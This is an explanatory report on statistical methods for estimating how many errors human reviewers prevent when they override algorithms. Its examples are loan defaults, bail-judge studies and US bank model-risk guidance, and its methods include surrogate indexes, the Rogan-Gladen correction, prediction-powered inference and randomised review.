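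A new algorithm can change the relation between early and final outcomes even if the reviewers work as before. Suppose the lender's old records date from a time when many people who missed an early payment had never intended to repay. The new algorithm screens most of them out, and those who still miss a payment have usually forgotten. A missed payment now adds 10 percentage points to the risk of default instead of 30. Review then prevents 0.9 defaults per 100 borrowers, but an index based on the old records still gives 1.5. Old records may mislead in the same way when software, rather than a more thorough doctor, finds the additional polyps in a colonoscopy.

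Sigerson and colleagues report that indexes generally work only for experiments of the same kind and can become outdated even then. In their example, a company finds that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, then sends users a notification every seventh day. The notifications would raise activity after 7 days without creating the lasting interest that used to go with it. A review rule designed to improve the index could fail for the same reason.

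The index also works less well for permanent changes than for a single review when the loan begins. If officers review credit limits every year, the later reviews will affect defaults too, and outcomes from the first six months can't capture those effects.

The lender could detect some of these problems before the final outcomes arrive. It could use data from the first six months to predict the effect of review on defaults after one year, then after two, and compare each prediction with the measured effect. According to the World Bank, an earlier analysis of GAIN found that a six-quarter index closely tracked the programme's effects two, three and four years after people entered the trial. If the lender's predictions fail after one year, it has good reason to distrust its five-year estimate, though an accurate one-year prediction doesn't guarantee that the five-year estimate is right.

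The experts prefer to learn the weights from earlier experiments rather than ordinary records, because experiments show what happens when an intervention changes the early outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes a way to estimate long-term effects from a company's past experiments even without short-term surrogates. But learning weights from experiments alone requires at least as many long-running experiments as the index has early outcomes, and many online platforms have too few. A lender, hospital or probation agency that has never randomised its reviews has no such experiments, so its first trial of review should run until the final outcomes are known.

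## Estimating how many errors review prevented

A lender whose loan officers review an algorithm's decisions will want to know how many of its errors they corrected. It also needs to subtract the correct decisions they spoiled, because even an officer who reversed decisions at random would correct some errors. The quantity to estimate is

net errors prevented = errors corrected − correct decisions spoiled

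Only overrides affect this number. When the officer agrees with the algorithm, the applicant gets the same decision as without review.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans. The algorithm would approve 6,000 of them, and the officers override 1,200 of its decisions.

| | Officer approves | Officer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm approves | 5,800 loans. Early and final outcomes become known, but review changed nothing. | 200 blocked loans. Neither outcome ever becomes known. |
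| Algorithm declines | 1,000 added loans. The early outcome is known within months and the final one within years. | 3,000 refusals. Neither outcome becomes known, but review changed nothing. |

An added loan corrects an error if the borrower repays and spoils a correct decision if the borrower defaults. The reverse is true of a blocked loan, but nobody can observe whether that borrower would have repaid. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this selective labels problem as a consultant to a small-loans company.

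The simple count weights both kinds of error equally, but a lender usually loses more from a default than it earns from a good loan. If one default loses as much as five good loans earn, each default should count as much as five wrongful refusals. As D'Amour points out, the two errors also harm different people. Defaults hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicant.

### Correcting the early default rate

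Suppose 4% of the 1,000 added loans go into early payment default. The gap between this rate and the eventual default rate depends on sensitivity (the share of eventual defaulters who default early) and specificity (the share of eventual repayers who don't default early).

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978, for use with medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the observed rate as a mixture of true and false alarms:

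observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity is 30% and specificity is 99%, the eventual default rate is 0.03/0.29, or about 10%. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 103 will eventually default. Thirty-one of them default early, as do 9 of the 897 who eventually repay, for a total of 40 observed early defaults.

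Suppose the officers are good at spotting people who will default early, perhaps because they phone employers and turn away applicants who invented a job. Of every 100 eventual defaulters, 30 would have defaulted early and 70 later. If the officers refuse 18 of the 30 and none of the 70, only 12 of the remaining 82 will default early. Sensitivity is then about 15%, and the same 4% early default rate implies an eventual default rate of 0.03/0.14, or about 21%.

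| Assumption about the 1,000 added loans | Eventual defaults | Net errors prevented | Net benefit if a default counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only early defaulters default | 40 | +920 | +760 |
| Sensitivity is 30% | 103 | +794 | +382 |
| Sensitivity is 15% | 214 | +572 | −284 |

In the last row, the added loans lose the lender money. The early defaults are the same in all three rows, so they can't show which row is right. This problem could arise in practice, because the British loan examiners were skilled at avoiding early defaults but not at choosing profitable customers.

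### Accuracy among overridden cases

The lender therefore has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for the overridden loans, because a figure for the whole portfolio comes mostly from loans on which the officer and the algorithm agreed. Suppose that 2.5% of those 5,800 agreed loans default early and that sensitivity among them is 22.5%, which implies an eventual default rate of about 7%. The added loans then have 1.6 times the early default rate of the agreed loans but three times the eventual default rate.

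Edwards and colleagues also apply the formula separately to each group they compare, unless accuracy is the same across groups. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of people checking alarms about machine vibration, shows how much accuracy can vary. In a blind test on the hardest cases, reviewers wrongly flagged 58% of the normal recordings. The study assumed this rate was 5% to 10% for easy batches and 15% to 30% for a batch with many hard cases. Overrides probably include many hard cases too, because they are cases where the officer and the algorithm disagree.

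Researchers don't always have the data to do this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. Its validation sample included no pairs of human reviewers, so it had to assume the error rates were the same for those pairs.

Specificity matters as much as sensitivity when early defaults are rare. With sensitivity at 30%, lowering the assumed specificity from 99% to 98% reduces the estimated default rate from 10% to 7%. Lowering it to 95% gives an estimate of −4%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the assumed accuracy could not have produced the observed rate, so the evaluator can rule out those values of sensitivity and specificity as a pair.

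The formula also magnifies errors when its denominator is small. At 0.14, as in the last row of the table, an error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes one of 7 points in the estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which tested the correction on AI models that grade other models' answers, found an average denominator of 0.05 for computer code, which would multiply an error by 20.

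The accuracy figures are also estimates. If the lender measured sensitivity on 100 past defaulters and specificity on 400 past repayers, the 95% confidence interval for the 21% would run from about 7% to 36%. Following 30 of the added loans to the end would give an equally precise estimate, but years later. In a real example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

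Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. As one alternative, Edwards and colleagues suggest drawing repeated random samples from both the main data and the validation data to see how much the estimate varies.

### What older loans can show

Older overridden loans that have already ended are the natural place to measure accuracy. The correction assumes that eventual defaulters miss early payments as often as they used to, while the surrogate index, which also uses old loans, assumes that borrowers who miss an early payment are as likely to default as they used to be.

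These assumptions can give very different answers. Suppose that 4% of the old loans defaulted early and 10% eventually, with the 30% sensitivity and 99% specificity used above. If 8% of a new batch default early, the correction estimates that 24% will eventually default, while an index based on early default alone estimates 13%. The correction is right if the officers have approved more bad risks of the same kind as before, but both estimates may be wrong if something like a new payment date has changed who misses early payments.

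*Causal Judge Evaluation* compared the correction with a method that, like the index, predicts the final result from the early one. About half of the test cases were positive. When 30% or 70% of the validation cases were positive, the predictive method was off by 14 percentage points and the correction by less than 1 on average. The predictive method needed less data when both sets had the same share of positive cases.

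Neither method is reliable if the officers have started selecting a different kind of borrower, as in the example where sensitivity falls to 15%. Accuracy measured on older overrides would reveal this change only if it had already begun when the officers approved those loans.

### Adding a few final outcomes

Evaluators can also combine early outcomes for all cases with final outcomes for some. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, treat surrogates as "supplements instead of replacements" because they think the conditions for replacing the final outcome almost always fail in practice. Their method doesn't need Prentice's criterion, but it requires that the choice of which cases to follow depends only on recorded information and that every kind of case has some chance of being followed.

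The simplest choice is a random sample. The lender could instead follow a larger share of borrowers with clean early records, because most of the hidden defaults are among them, but it would then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Following only the borrowers who answer a letter would not work, since they may differ from the others in ways nobody recorded.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the followed sample to measure how wrong the predictions are. For an average, the method amounts to

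estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (actual − predicted) in the followed sample

Suppose an index predicts that 10% of the added loans will default, and the lender follows a random sample of 100. The index predicts 10 defaults in this sample, but 21 occur. The lender adds the 11-percentage-point error to the original prediction and estimates that 21% of all the added loans will default. The lender can make this correction without knowing that sensitivity has fallen, because it can measure the resulting error in the sample.

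Poor predictions can make this estimate less precise than one based on the followed sample alone, though they don't bias it. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions less weight when they are inaccurate. When the unfollowed cases far outnumber the followed ones, good weighting reduces the number of final outcomes needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the prediction and the outcome. For early default with 15% sensitivity, the correlation is 0.29, so the lender would need to follow 91 loans instead of 100, which is hardly worth the effort. A larger reduction would require several early outcomes that together predict default much better. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing the sample size, and warns that researchers who treat predictions as real outcomes will plan studies that are too small.

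These methods save the most when final outcomes are expensive to collect, as when a screening programme has to pay for MRI scans of women it has cleared. A lender gets its repayment records almost for free but still has to wait for them. The methods also don't help with the blocked loans, because none of those has an outcome. The lender could learn about them by approving a small random sample of the applicants its officers want to block, which would mean accepting some extra defaults.

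### Randomising review

Another way to deal with the blocked loans is to choose at random which applications the officers review. The algorithm alone decides the others. With enough applicants, both groups contain about the same number of people who would repay. Each additional good borrower who gets a loan in the reviewed group therefore means one fewer wrongful refusal, even though nobody can identify the people refused. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove this for a comparison of judges with and without an algorithm's advice, and the same reasoning gives

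net errors prevented = increase in repaid loans − increase in defaulted loans

Suppose the lender randomly assigns half of 20,000 applicants to each group. The reviewed group is the same as before, with 214 defaults among the added loans. Of the 200 people whose loans the officers blocked, 100 would have defaulted.

| Per 10,000 applicants | Algorithm alone | With officers |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 6,000 | 6,800 |
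| Repaid | 5,500 | 6,186 |
| Defaulted | 500 (8.3%) | 614 (9.0%) |
| Defaulted early | 205 (3.4%) | 184 (2.7%) |

Review led to 686 more repaid loans and 114 more defaults, so it prevented 572 errors on balance. If one default counts as much as five repaid loans, the net benefit is 686 − 570, or +116. This total is positive only because of the blocked loans, which contributed +400, while the added loans contributed −284. However, the lender never saw whether any of the blocked loans would have been repaid.

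Randomising review does not make the surrogate reliable. The early default rate is lower in the reviewed group, but the eventual rate is higher, because the officers mostly turned away people who would have defaulted early. If the lender applied the correction with 30% sensitivity in both groups, it would expect 400 defaults in the reviewed group instead of 614 and credit the officers with preventing 1,000 errors. The lender needs either a separate measure of accuracy for each group or the final outcomes.

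### Bounds, and two studies of bail judges

Where the law requires a person to decide, an experiment cannot include a group in which the algorithm acts alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation when choosing between cash bail and release without a deposit. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly reduce errors.

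Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the algorithm alone by calculating bounds, the best and worst results consistent with the data. D'Amour explains that with one group of human decisions, the uncertainty comes from people the human refused but the algorithm would have accepted. For the lender, these are the applicants for the 200 blocked loans. Blocking the loans prevented 200 errors if all the applicants would have defaulted, and caused 200 if all would have repaid.

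A lender without a randomised comparison could report a range that also covers the uncertainty about sensitivity. If sensitivity among the added loans is between 15% and 30%, review prevented between 372 and 994 errors. If each default counts five times, the range is −484 to +1,382, so the lender can't tell whether review helped.

The bounds in Wisconsin were narrow enough to be useful. The algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

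Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a less favorable conclusion about judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. These judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Angelova and colleagues counted missed court dates and new arrests before the case ended, and compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate so that a lenient judge would not look unskilled merely for releasing more people.

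Angelova and colleagues also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, so they could compare strict and lenient judges. Suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of 18% if judges released everyone. The method depends on the trend continuing, but they got similar results with several ways of extending it.

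Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. If Angelova and colleagues had only assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

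The two studies differ partly because they measure different things. The Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail in 37% of the cases where the judge did not see its advice, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted unnecessary bail as an error, so the algorithm's harshness counted against it. Angelova and colleagues designed their comparison to remove differences in harshness. An evaluator should therefore decide beforehand whether to credit reviewers for changing how many people are approved, or only for choosing better which people to approve.

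### What American bank supervisors expect

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on checking models (SR 11-7 in the Federal Reserve's version). The OCC (2011) told banks to back-test their models, which means comparing forecasts with actual outcomes over the period the forecasts covered. For models with long forecast periods, it recommended "early warning" measures starting soon after a model is introduced. It called these important complements but "not substitutes for back-testing", which banks should still do later.

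Under the guidance, banks were also to record the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. If overrides were frequent or consistently improved on the model, the model probably needed rebuilding. A bank following this advice would have collected much of the data needed to estimate how many errors its reviewers prevented.

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) still recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, such as by back-testing. But it omits the warning that early measures are no substitute for back-testing and the advice on tracking overrides. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. American banks therefore have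 less regulatory pressure to wait for final outcomes, though the statistical reason for waiting has not changed.

The new guidance applies to conventional credit-scoring models but excludes generative AI and AI agents. In early November 2026, the OCC published a separate framework for examiners that covers those systems, including human oversight and performance monitoring. Newsroom America describes it as a resource that sets no new expectations for banks.
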